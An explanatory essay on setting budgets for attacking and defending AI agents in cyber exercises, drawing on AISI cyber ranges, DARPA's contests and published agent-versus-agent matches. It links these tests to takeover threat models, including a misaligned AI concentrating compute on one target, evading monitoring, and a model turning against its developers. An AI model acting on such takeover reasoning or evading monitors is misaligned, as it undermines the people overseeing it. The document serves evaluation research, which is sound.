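# How much compute, time and model access to give attacking and defending AI in test exercises

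## What has to be budgeted when AI attacks AI

In an AI attack/defence exercise, one AI system tries to break into a target and another tries to keep it out. Each is usually an agent, a language model that repeatedly reads the output of its last command, picks the next one and runs it through ordinary software tools. Researchers use these exercises to compare attackers and defenders. In AI safety, the comparison matters mainly because a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) might attempt a takeover and succeed. A takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over human institutions against the will of the people in them. Most of the experiments are in cybersecurity, where a program can check whether a break-in worked, so they provide only indirect evidence about takeover.

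Before a test exercise starts, the people running it have to decide what resources each side gets. Every agent uses inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model on a task. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, or in dollars. If the attacker has ten times as much compute as the defender and wins, nobody can tell whether attacking is easier than defending or the attacker just had more compute.

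### One network, with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks and defences. The range had two web servers with the same known security hole and four databases behind them. The researchers planted six flags, secret strings that prove an intruder got in, and gave an attacker running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 one hour to find them. With no defender, the attacker found all six within half an hour.

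Then they added an active defender, meaning a person or AI that watches a system during an attack and responds to it. The defender ran on the same model and had administrator rights on all six machines. Within three minutes it had locked down remote logins and set up firewalls everywhere, and the attacker got nothing in the full hour. Running the defender cost $2.81.

The same attacker, on the same network with the same hour, therefore scores six or zero. The first score measures the weakness of the network as much as the strength of the attacker, and much published testing reports only that kind of score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first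 to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A newer version later finished in six of ten. But the range has no active defenders, does not penalize the attacker for setting off alarms, and starts with the attacker already inside the network. AISI says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The US standards agency NIST similarly limited its finding on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that finished the same range once in ten attempts, to small, weakly defended networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had already named the ability to avoid a monitoring system as probably the first thing to check, and said that capture-the-flag puzzles, the older style of test, hardly ever include good monitoring.

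Undefended tests can also hide differences between attackers. *ZERO-APT* (2026) compared its attack system with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, against an AI defender at three levels of strength. At the weakest level, where the defender caught 3.3% of attacks, both attackers succeeded 94% of the time. At the middle level, where it caught 31.4%, Claude Code's success rate was 14 percentage points lower than the other system's.

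Comparing runs with and without a defender does not isolate the defender's effect if the budgets also change. On a larger military-style range, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker took every machine when there was no defender and none of the 15 when there was one. But the undefended result took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the researchers stopped the defended run at just under seven hours because the attacker had stalled. Two of the undefended sessions, of roughly four and ten hours, had also ended with only three machines taken. Both the defender and the shorter run may have contributed to the drop to zero.

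### What a designer hands out

The budget has to cover more than tokens and hours. Useful settings for it come from another exercise, in which Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025, *Cybersecurity AI*) ran 23 matches between two AI teams, each attacking the other's machine while protecting its own.

| Resource | What the designer fixes | A setting from a published exercise |
|---|---|---|
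| Token budget | The most text, in tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt | 100 million per run on The Last Ones (AISI) |
| Dollars | The most a side may pay for its model | Often no cap, only a bill afterwards: $2.81 for the defender above |
| Wall-clock time | How long the match lasts, and who starts first | 15 minutes for both teams (Balassone and colleagues); a 30-minute head start for the defender on the larger ranges (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) |
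| Parallel agents | How many agents work at once | One defender for a whole network, or one per machine (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) |
| Model | Which trained model runs each side | Claude Sonnet 4 for everyone (Balassone and colleagues) |
| Tools | Which software the agent may use | Network scanners and break-in kits for the attacker, monitoring consoles for the defender (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) |
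| Starting knowledge and access | Maps, passwords, a foothold inside | A network address for the attacker, the root password for the defender (Balassone and colleagues) |

Budget parity means giving the attacker and defender the same amount of a stated resource. The budget ratio is the defender's budget divided by the attacker's, in the same unit. For example, if the defender has 200 million tokens and the attacker has 50 million, the ratio is 4.

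Exercises may also need to budget the attacker's risk of detection. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) defines an attacker's budget as tokens, time and the highest risk of detection it will accept. Acceptable risk trades off against the other two, since an attacker can scan quickly and conspicuously or spend hours avoiding detection. This risk matters only if someone is monitoring for attacks, and the study leaves out defenders who adapt.

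More of a resource does not always make a side stronger, either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested alias2-mini, a much smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own hardware. It captured no flags as an attacker on the platform that hosted the six-machine network, but it defended that network exactly as well as Opus 4.6. Two models can therefore perform equally in one role and very differently in the other, which makes "equal model strength" harder to define than it sounds. On a tougher corporate range, the small model ran 66 defending agents in parallel, locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour, and lost as many machines as an undefended network had.

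### Why the budgets cannot all match

Three of these resources are tied together by simple arithmetic. Roughly,

dollars = tokens × price per token

wall-clock time = tokens ÷ (tokens per second per agent × number of agents)

If the two sides run different models, with different prices and speeds, then equal tokens mean unequal dollars, and usually unequal time as well.

When two models have different prices, giving each side the same amount of money gives them different numbers of tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at July 2026 prices. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Suppose a designer puts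 Opus on one side and V4-Pro on the other and allows each $85. The Opus side gets 100 million tokens, while the V4-Pro side gets about 7.1 billion, 71 times as many. If the designer instead allows each side 100 million tokens, the Opus side spends 71 times as much money.

Neither version is obviously the fair one. V4-Pro is the weaker model, and under the same token limit it got less far through the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is itself well short of the frontier. A designer might try to correct for this by comparing what each result costs. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, a factor of about 45. How the two sides' budgets compare therefore depends on whether the designer counts tokens or dollars.

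It also depends on the date. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's peak-hour prices twelvefold for cached input, threefold for fresh input and four and a half times for output, and set off-peak prices at half the new peak rates, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) gives the same rise in output price, from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens at peak. If Claude's prices did not change, the 71 would shrink to between 6 and 48, depending on the mix of tokens and the time of day in Beijing. A dollar budget is therefore almost meaningless a few months later unless it includes a date and a price list.

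The mix of cached and fresh input matters because providers charge much less for cached input, which is text they have already processed and can reuse. An agent rereads its own history at nearly every step, so cached text can make up most of what it reads. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, reports that this newer DeepSeek model's off-peak price per million tokens is $0.003 for cached input and $0.15 for fresh input. At those prices, reading 100 million tokens would cost $0.30 if all of them were cached and $15 if none were.

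Balassone and colleagues removed the price gap by putting the same model on both sides. They also gave the teams identical machines and the same 15-minute limit, but token use and costs still differed. Over the 23 matches, one team read 7.56 million tokens and the other 5.55 million, for recorded costs of $112 and $82. In one match, the team that used more tokens had the smaller bill ($4.97 against $6.75), which the paper does not explain.

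Equal time raises another problem for defenders, because the amount they have to read depends on activity on the network. *BlueSTAR* (2026) calculates the token use of a defender that feeds its model every raw event from the security logs. At 167 events a second and about 1,400 tokens per event, an eight-minute attack produces about 112 million tokens. That exceeds the whole allowance AISI gives an attacker on The Last Ones, and with Claude Opus 4.7 it would cost $560. A different design gives the model a condensed signal once a minute and uses about 5,200 tokens over the same eight minutes. The number of tokens a defender uses can therefore vary by a factor of about 20,000 depending on the engineering around the model, so a parity rule written in tokens would affect these two defenders very differently.

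A designer cannot give both sides the same knowledge and access without defeating the purpose of the exercise. A defender can hardly protect a system without the root password, but an attacker who has it has nothing left to break into. Even the fairest exercise therefore equalises only the resources its designer chooses.

### Three positions, and why takeover raises the stakes

Researchers disagree about how to set these budgets. Some want to give both sides the same tokens, time or model, so that a difference in results reflects their roles and not their resources. Others want unequal budgets that match a real threat. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues justify their defender's inside knowledge this way, since real defenders know their own networks and intruders have to discover them. Still others want to run the contest at many budgets and report the results at each, because success rates keep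 changing as the token budget grows, as AISI found for attackers.

The choice of budget ratio matters for takeover for two reasons. First, the companies, governments and other institutions that a takeover would have to overcome start out with most of the world's computing hardware and can run AI models of their own, so an equal-budget contest gives the attacker a far larger share than it would begin with. Second, the attacker can concentrate its whole budget on one target, while the defenders have to cover all of theirs. Suppose defenders hold 100 times the attacker's compute and spread it evenly over 1,000 targets. They then have 100 times the attacker's budget overall, but only 0.1 times its budget at whichever target it picks. Researchers running an experiment on a single target could cite either ratio as realistic.

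Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' networks show both sides of this on a small scale. When their defender guarded only one of two web servers, the attacker used the same flaw to get in through the other and took four of the six flags. On a network of 30 machines, ten of them web servers with a common flaw, guarding a single web server barely helped: the attacker took 18 flags, against 20 with no defender. Thirty defenders, one per machine, stopped the attacker completely for $63, and a single defender with administrator rights over all 30 machines did the same for $1.31. The single defender is an example of shared defence, work that protects many targets at once, as a fix to widely used software does. But the firewall rules that kept the attacker out also made every server on the network unreachable, a loss that the budget doesn't count and that few real organisations could accept for long.

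## The case for giving both sides the same budget

Giving both sides the same budget makes it easier to tell why their results differ. If both sides run the same model for the same time on the same machine, a difference in results reflects the difficulty of the two roles. If only the models differ, it points to the models instead. Equal budgets are also easy to state, so other researchers can repeat the test.

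Guo, Potter and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. They reasoned that an attacker needs only one exploit that works, whereas a defender has to stop them all. Attackers can also fail with little consequence and try again, while organisations such as hospitals take a long time to install fixes. In response, Balassone and colleagues accept that such delays exist but say they come from organisations. They defend their 23 matches on the grounds that a test with identical conditions for both roles can measure how hard the roles are without those delays.

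Their matches were attack/defence contests, in which each team both attacks and defends, so the format treats the two teams equally almost automatically. But it doesn't guarantee that attack and defence get equal resources, as an older contest between machines shows.

### DARPA's two contests

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked flaws in one another's software and repaired their own. The systems were built before the era of language models. Advanced HPC, which supplied the hardware, built eight racks of 64 computers each, including one spare rack. Davidson's *A League of Extraordinary Machines* also lists 64 computers for Xandra, the system that came second, with 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory in total. Under the rules in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists*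 (2016), the teams lost access to their machines the afternoon before the contest, and the systems competed without human help.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the scoring, write in *House Rules* that they wanted a rerun of any round with the same inputs to give the same scores, so they supplied the programs with random numbers from a generator with a known starting value. Clock time, which they used to measure how much a team's network filter slowed its services, was hard to control because small differences in how the operating system scheduled work changed the readings. They got repeatable timings only after moving the whole infrastructure to another operating system, and they advise other designers to avoid clock time as a metric.

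Contests between language-model agents now use time limits to set the budget. How much work an agent can do in a fixed time depends partly on how quickly the model provider's servers answer. Balassone and colleagues report that limits on how often their agents could call the model caused delays, so 15 minutes probably did not always allow the same amount of work.

DARPA also let each team divide its equal share of hardware as it liked. Xandra's team gave 80% of its computing power to attack, 10% to defence and 10% to management, according to Davidson, yet Xandra ranked first of the seven in defence and fourth in attack. These labels are rough, since finding a flaw to attack also shows where to patch. Still, equal budgets for the teams did not mean equal budgets for attack and defence. A contest like this can show which team built the better system, but not how attack and defence compare at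 equal compute.

The scoring rules also affected the results. A team that replaced one of its programs with a patched version scored nothing for that service in that round, a rule meant to simulate the harm from downtime. A team lost no points for leaving a flawed program unpatched unless a rival successfully attacked it, which happened for only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. Price and colleagues conclude that teams would have scored more by waiting for a successful attack before patching. In Davidson's tally, defensive measures gained points overall for two of the seven systems and lost between about 10,400 and 24,700 points for each of the other five. Much of that loss came from the organisers' downtime rule, so the totals alone don't show that automated defence isn't worthwhile.

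DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in 2025, gave each team the same amount of money to spend instead of the same hardware. Teams found and fixed flaws in real open-source software and did not attack each other. Each of the seven teams had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits for a final of about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. Under the official rules from AIxCC (2025), work that a team submitted after using up either budget did not count.

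The teams did not spend the same amounts, though. The winner, Team Atlanta, used $73,900 of its cloud budget and $29,400 of its model credits, the most of any team. Third-placed Theori spent roughly half as much on language models as either of the top two, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second. Together the seven teams spent $359,000, by AIxCC's count, out of a possible $945,000. An equal ceiling is still a fair rule for a competition, because deciding how much to spend is one of the skills being tested. But it doesn't show what each system would have achieved with the full $135,000.

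Equal limits are now common in smaller contests too. Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) gave every entrant $10 of model credit and 15 minutes per task, although its entrants only attacked.

### One model in both roles

Balassone and colleagues went further than DARPA by using one model, Claude Sonnet 4, for both attack and defense. They held their matches on a platform run by Hack The Box, which hosts hacking games. Each team ran an attacking agent and a defending agent at the same time, so the 23 matches gave 46 attempts at each role.

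The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran commands or logged in on the other team's machine. Attackers succeeded 13 times out of 46 (28.3%). For defence, the researchers used several definitions of success, each stricter than the last.

| What counts as a successful defence | Successes out of 46 | Rate | p-value against the attackers' 28.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.0193 |
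| Fixed a flaw and kept every service fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.8127 |
| The same, and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% | 0.2057 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two true rates were equal, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, defenders did better than attackers when any fix counted, but not when the fix also had to leave the service running. The defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

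The paper describes the two stricter comparisons as near-parity between attack and defence, but the data are too limited to show that. On the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead runs from minus 3.6 to plus 29.7 percentage points, so attackers could have a slight disadvantage or a very large advantage. Failing to find a difference in 46 attempts is weak evidence that there is none.

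In their match-by-match results, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines whose defender had fixed something (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defender had fixed nothing (24%). If patching had reliably kept intruders out, the first rate should have been clearly lower. Some machines were probably easier both to attack and to repair. Some fixes may also have come too late or closed a hole that the attacker wasn't using. Hack The Box does not publish a list of each machine's flaws, so the researchers could not tell how many remained open.

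Neither the attackers nor the defenders were very good. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and in nine of those nobody captured a flag and both teams' services stayed up throughout. In six matches neither team broke in or fixed anything. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were won by capturing flags, and the other eight were won by the team whose services were more available. When most attempts fail, a contest reveals little about how attack and defence compare, however fair its budgets are.

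When both sides use the same model, they should win about equally often, which gives researchers a check that unequal designs lack. But Team 2 won nine of the 11 decided matches, even though Team 1 used more tokens. Evenly matched teams would produce a split at least that lopsided about 6.5% of the time, so this may be luck. The researchers also did not randomise or alternate the set-up between teams, so an unnoticed difference between them could explain the result instead.

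Repeating the experiment would help settle the question, and repeatability is supposed to be one advantage of equal budgets. But Hack The Box shut down the platform in June 2025.

### What the equal clock left unequal

The defending agent started with more access than the attacking agent. It had the root password, which gives full control of a Linux machine, so it could open the program's source code immediately. The attacking agent had only a network address and had to work out from outside what was running.

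Spending was not equal either. The widest gap came in a match where one team spent $11.87 and the other $1.83, and neither achieved anything. Balassone and colleagues report costs by team, with a few missing, and do not split them between the attacking and defending agents, so their figures cannot show whether the two roles used similar amounts of compute.

The agents also had some human help. Attackers struggled with a common tool for controlling a machine remotely, so people steered them towards alternatives. The researchers say this used up time and that the agents did not always follow the advice. Nobody measured how much of this help each role received.

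Giving both sides 15 minutes can still favor one of them, because the roles need different amounts of time. An attacker usually has to map the machine, find a flaw, exploit it, and then find a second weakness that gives it administrator rights. A defender in these matches needed one fix to count as having patched something. Suppose a full attack takes 25 minutes and a fix takes 10. In a 15-minute match, the defender would succeed and the attacker would fail. In a 30-minute match, the same agents could both succeed, if the fix closed a different hole from the one the attacker used.

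The results fit this pattern. Attackers got in 13 times, captured the first flag six times and captured the second, which needs administrator rights, only once. One attacking agent found ways to gain those rights but captured no flag. The researchers list lack of time and the difficulty of the later steps among the likely reasons. The attacker on the six-machine network described in the first section took up to half an hour to find all its flags with nobody defending, so a 15-minute limit could have made it look weaker.

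A short time limit also helps the defender, because keeping a service up and intruders out for 15 minutes is much less demanding than doing so for a month, and attackers can't try again once time runs out.

The same budget can favour the attacker when the attack is quick. In one match, Team 1's attacker used a flaw in how a website built its pages to read files on Team 2's machine before Team 2's defender had found it. Team 1's defender had meanwhile closed the same flaw and two others on its own machine, so Team 2's attacker failed when it tried the same routes. The machines started out identical, and the results differed because of which agent reached the flaw first. A five-minute head start for all defenders, or for all attackers, might have changed the overall rates considerably.

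A designer can keep the budgets equal and still see how the time limit affects the results by recording when each event happened, not just whether it happened before time ran out. Balassone and colleagues recommend this for future work. If most break-ins come in the last few minutes, for example, the time limit is probably holding attackers back, and the success rate at minute 15 shouldn't be read as a general comparison of the roles.

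### Different models on the same clock

Researchers can also use equal conditions to compare models. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 20-minute matches on ten machines, where each team had one attacking and one defending agent per machine. All agents ran in the same software. The researchers built the machines themselves and published the configurations, which avoids depending on another company's platform.

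They compared the other models with alias1, which comes from Alias Robotics, the security company where all the authors work. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, alias1 won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two.

There are too few games here to rank the models. Leaving out ties, GPT-5 beat alias1 by four to two, but two equally strong players would produce a split at least that uneven in about 69% of six-game series. The three-to-two result against Sonnet 4 is the closest possible split of five games. Equal conditions still provide a fair starting point for collecting more results, because neither model had an easier machine or role.

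The scoring explains some of the ties. A team earned 13 points for each minute in which its service passed an automatic check, and lost points if the service failed. Passing every check for twenty minutes was therefore worth about 260 points, close to the 300 available for capturing both flags on a machine. Two teams that kept their services running and captured no flags would tie.

The rules fixed the time but set no limit on tokens or dollars. A model that generates text faster can try more commands in 20 minutes, so equal time rewards speed as well as skill. A designer may want that, since speed matters in a real intrusion. But a designer who wants to know which model reasons better about security would do well to equalise tokens instead, which could produce a different winner.

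Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also played alias1, running in their own agent software, against four rival systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both sides had equal time in each match, but alias1 played four matches and each rival played only one. The researchers report that alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best system, but that figure compares alias1's best scores with each rival's only scores. The extra tries are a large advantage when results vary as much as these do. On the average share of available points, alias1 led by 69.6% to 42.6%, or about 1.6 times. The matches also used only two machines, both rated very easy, which were the two on which alias1 had beaten GPT-5.

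Comparing the two sides' budgets means counting attempts as well as minutes. A side that reports the best of its four runs has in effect had four times the budget of a side that ran once.

All the models in these matches date from 2025, and later ones are far stronger. The best model in the CAIBench tests solved 46% of Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) cites a Meta evaluation in which a newer model, with a much larger compute allowance, solved 92.9% on the first attempt. The success rates from these contests are therefore a poor guide to how well current agents would attack or defend, but the lessons about how to set up a match are still more relevant.

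### Whether the test has to resemble a real conflict

The obvious objection to equal budgets is that they don't match any real conflict. A criminal group attacking a bank doesn't have the bank's security budget, and the two sides don't start work at the same moment. A result from two identical agents with 15 minutes each therefore doesn't seem to apply to any real attacker or defender.

Supporters of parity can reply that a controlled comparison doesn't have to be realistic. A drug trial gives two groups the same care apart from the drug, even though no hospital treats its patients that way, because otherwise nobody could tell what the drug had done. If one side in a security test has more money, better access and a stronger model, the result may be realistic but leave the cause of the outcome unclear.

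Equal budgets work well for comparing models when the models swap roles. Model A attacks while model B defends, then they switch, on the same machine and with the same budgets. If attacking is easier than defending, each model gets that advantage once, so it cancels out. Any remaining difference in their results comes from the models themselves or from luck, and running more matches reduces the effect of luck.

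Equal budgets work less well for comparing roles, because attack and defence have no natural common measure. In the 23 matches, defenders succeeded 15.2% of the time on the strictest definition and 54.3% on the loosest in the table. Counting every case where no intruder got in as a success raises the figure to 33 of 46, or 71.7%, but in many of those cases the attacker failed without the defender's doing anything to stop it. The budgets were identical throughout, so whether defence looked harder or easier than attack depended on what the researchers counted as a success.

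Giving both sides the same budget also leaves open how large that budget should be. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that teams in the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge had four hours and $100 of commercial model use per challenge. In the final, the $50,000 of credits came to about $940 for each of the 53 software projects. Teams were treated equally within each round, and the share of planted flaws they found rose from 37% to 86%, according to DARPA figures that Shapira cites. The teams had also improved their systems between rounds, so the larger budget explains some unknown part of the rise. If extra compute helps attackers and defenders by different amounts, which side leads could depend on the size of the budget.

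Equal conditions are a sensible baseline. The designer can then change one thing at a time, so that any change in the results has a known cause. Balassone and colleagues suggest adding the obstacles that slow down real defenders, such as having to release a fix in stages or finding that it breaks other software. If attackers get in 30% of the time when fixes take effect immediately and 50% of the time when they take a day, the delay accounts for the extra 20 points, provided there are enough matches to rule out chance. The Cyber Grand Challenge applied its downtime penalty to every team from the first round of the final. Running some rounds without the penalty would have shown how much of the five teams' losses came from that rule and how much from bad patches.

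## The case for unequal budgets that match a real threat

Supporters of unequal budgets argue that researchers who run an exercise to predict harm should name an attacker and a defender and copy the resources of each. A hospital that fears a ransomware gang, for example, needs to know who would win with the money, models, staff and time that each side actually has. It would learn little from a match between two identical agents. An exercise with copied resources can estimate what would happen, but it can't show whether attacking is harder than defending, because the two sides differ in too many ways.

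How much it matters to match budgets to a real threat depends on how unequal real attackers and defenders are. If they were nearly equal, the simpler design of equal budgets would work for both purposes.

### Cheap attempts and late defenders

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected most software for more than a decade. Tailoring an attack to one target often took experts months, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran crude automated tools against thousands. An AI agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of targets, and the attacker can make money even if nearly all of those attacks fail.

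Suppose an attempt costs $5 and works on one target in 200. An attacker who tries 10,000 targets spends $50,000 and gets into 50, at a cost per success of $1,000. If the average victim yields $5,000, the attacker makes $200,000 with an agent that fails 99.5% of the time. In a test with 46 attempts, as many as in the 23 matches described earlier, the same agent would have a 79% chance of never succeeding and therefore looking harmless.

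Retrying also works against a single organisation. With the same odds and one attempt a week, the chance of at least one break-in over a year is about 23% if the attempts are independent. They often aren't, because an agent that found no way in last week will probably find none this week if nothing has changed. But a working company usually has changed. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features, suppliers' updates and new employees can all create openings, and that even a security fix can introduce a flaw.

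Murphy and Stone focus mainly on the other side of the inequality. They distinguish companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security and have begun using AI to find flaws before releasing software, from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. They cite UK government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Trailing-edge organizations tend to raise their security spending sharply only after an attack has succeeded.

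Until recently this may have been a reasonable risk, because every attack took scarce human labour and most firms weren't worth the effort. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make many of these firms worth attacking before they have any reason to notice. An exercise that gives attacker and defender the same up-to-date agent represents Google's position much better than that of these firms.

The gap in timing may be as important as the gap in spending. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reproduces data on 3,549 exploited software flaws. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Most of this drop came before AI agents could do such work, and attackers exploit fewer than 1% of all published flaws. But a firm that takes two weeks to install updates will often be exposed to a working exploit for most of that time. A realistic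 exercise would therefore let the attacker use some flaws from the start and give the defender the fixes much later.

The evidence from real incidents is newer and thinner. In September 2026 David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but that attacks had not yet risen to match. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This fits Murphy and Stone's prediction fairly well, since AI is making it faster and cheaper to attack organisations that neglect the basics.

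### Setting a realistic ratio

To turn a real threat into budgets, a designer has to choose an attacker and the asset it wants, work out what the defender actually spends on protecting that asset, and then shrink both budgets by the same factor.

Choosing which attacker to imitate determines model access as well as budget. Zhuo and colleagues describe a criminal who wants profit, understands the technology, can use the best AI agents available, and has no inside access or government-level abilities. The NCSC's account of recent attacks suggests a somewhat poorer attacker, who combines freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and it later found a smaller gap. An exercise that imitates an ordinary gang might therefore use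 a good open-weight model, while a frontier model without safeguards would be a better choice for imitating a hostile government.

The attacker's starting knowledge needs the same care. *Certifying Ghosts* cites a 2024 test by Fang and colleagues in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given the published description of each, but 7% without them. Current models are far more capable, but a designer still has to decide whether to tell the attacker what is wrong with the target.

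The asset determines what counts as a win. If the gang wants to steal patient records, it wins once it has copied them. If it wants to shut down the hospital's computers for ransom, the defender can lose some machines, restore them from backups and still win. The asset also helps determine how long the exercise should last and which systems it should include. AISI already designs its simulated networks partly this way. Ghanem describes how it moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building custom networks around the risks it wants to understand.

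The defender's spending is harder to establish. It includes salaries, security software and the time managers take to approve a fix, as well as any AI. Only some of that spending protects the asset in question. The designer also has to separate preparation, such as closing known holes, from the live budget for watching and responding during an attack.

Suppose a hospital group spends $100,000 of its $600,000 annual security budget on protecting patient records, and a gang spends $10,000 on compute and stolen access to try to get them. The hospital's budget for protecting the records is 10 times the gang's. Dividing both by 20 keeps that ratio and gives the defender $5,000 and the attacker $500 in the exercise. Delays need scaling too. If the gang needs two days of work and the hospital takes 14 days to install a fix, then in an exercise where the attack takes two hours, the fix should arrive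 after 14 hours, when the match would already be over in most exercises.

### What an attack is worth

An attacker who wants profit won't knowingly spend more on an attack than it expects to earn. If stealing the hospital's records would bring in $200,000 and the gang thinks it has a 10% chance of success, it should spend at most $20,000, so the $10,000 in the example is plausible. A government doesn't have to keep to this limit, and neither would an AI system that wanted power rather than money.

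Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, made a more detailed calculation for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. They estimated that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an attacker using an AI agent to scan contracts continuously breaks even when the flaw is worth $6,000, while a defender doing the same scanning breaks even at $60,000.

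The calculation is roughly this:

break-even value = cost per scan ÷ (share of contracts with a flaw × chance that the agent can exploit it × share of the money that the scanner keeps)

With one flaw per 1,000 contracts, a break-even value of $6,000 is about $6 per contract scanned, after allowing for exploits that fail. An attacker keeps everything it steals, but the defender in this calculation reports the flaw for a reward of about 10% of the money at risk, so it needs a flaw worth ten times as much to cover the same scanning cost.

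The tenfold gap therefore comes entirely from the size of the reward. Cheaper tokens or a better model would lower both break-even values and leave the ratio at ten. A company scanning its own contracts stands to lose the full amount, so if its scans cost the same and succeed as often as the attacker's, it also breaks even at $6,000. The result is a good reason to pay larger rewards, but it doesn't show that defence in general needs ten times the budget.

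The break-even values are less certain than their ratio because they depend on how often the agent succeeds. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested five agents on 22 real smart-contract incidents, allowing six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent scored 61.1% on EVMBench's own curated tasks. The agents often recognised a flaw but couldn't put together the sequence of loans, approvals and transfers needed to profit from it. If the real chance of success is 3% rather than 60%, both break-even values rise twentyfold. Zero successes in 110 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of 2% or 3%, and models have improved considerably since that test in March 2026. But a designer who takes a success rate from a curated benchmark may badly overestimate how much an attacker can earn, and therefore how much it would spend.

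### A defender with no live budget

Tests without an active defender are the extreme case of unequal budgets. The people who built the network may have prepared it well, but the budget for responding to the attack is zero.

In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had solved its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

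OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while the median was 15.4 hours and $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. Constantin reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its ranges.

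Twelve successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 78%, but only under the test's conditions. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. If that error was present in every run, more runs would not show how much it helped.

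Whether a live ratio of zero is realistic depends on the organisation. It is a fair approximation for one of Murphy and Stone's neglected firms on a weekend, but such a firm probably wouldn't have spent five months securing its network. A well-prepared bank would usually have people on duty too. The defender in Zero Energy prepared carefully but never looks at its alarms, and few real organisations combine the two.

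The attacker is also unusual, because most criminals can't get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. Someone at the company that built it could, and so could a government that stole it. The attacker could also be the model itself, if it turned against its developers. For these attackers, switching off the safeguards makes the test more realistic.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A test without a live defender is a reasonable way to measure capability, but it is much weaker evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

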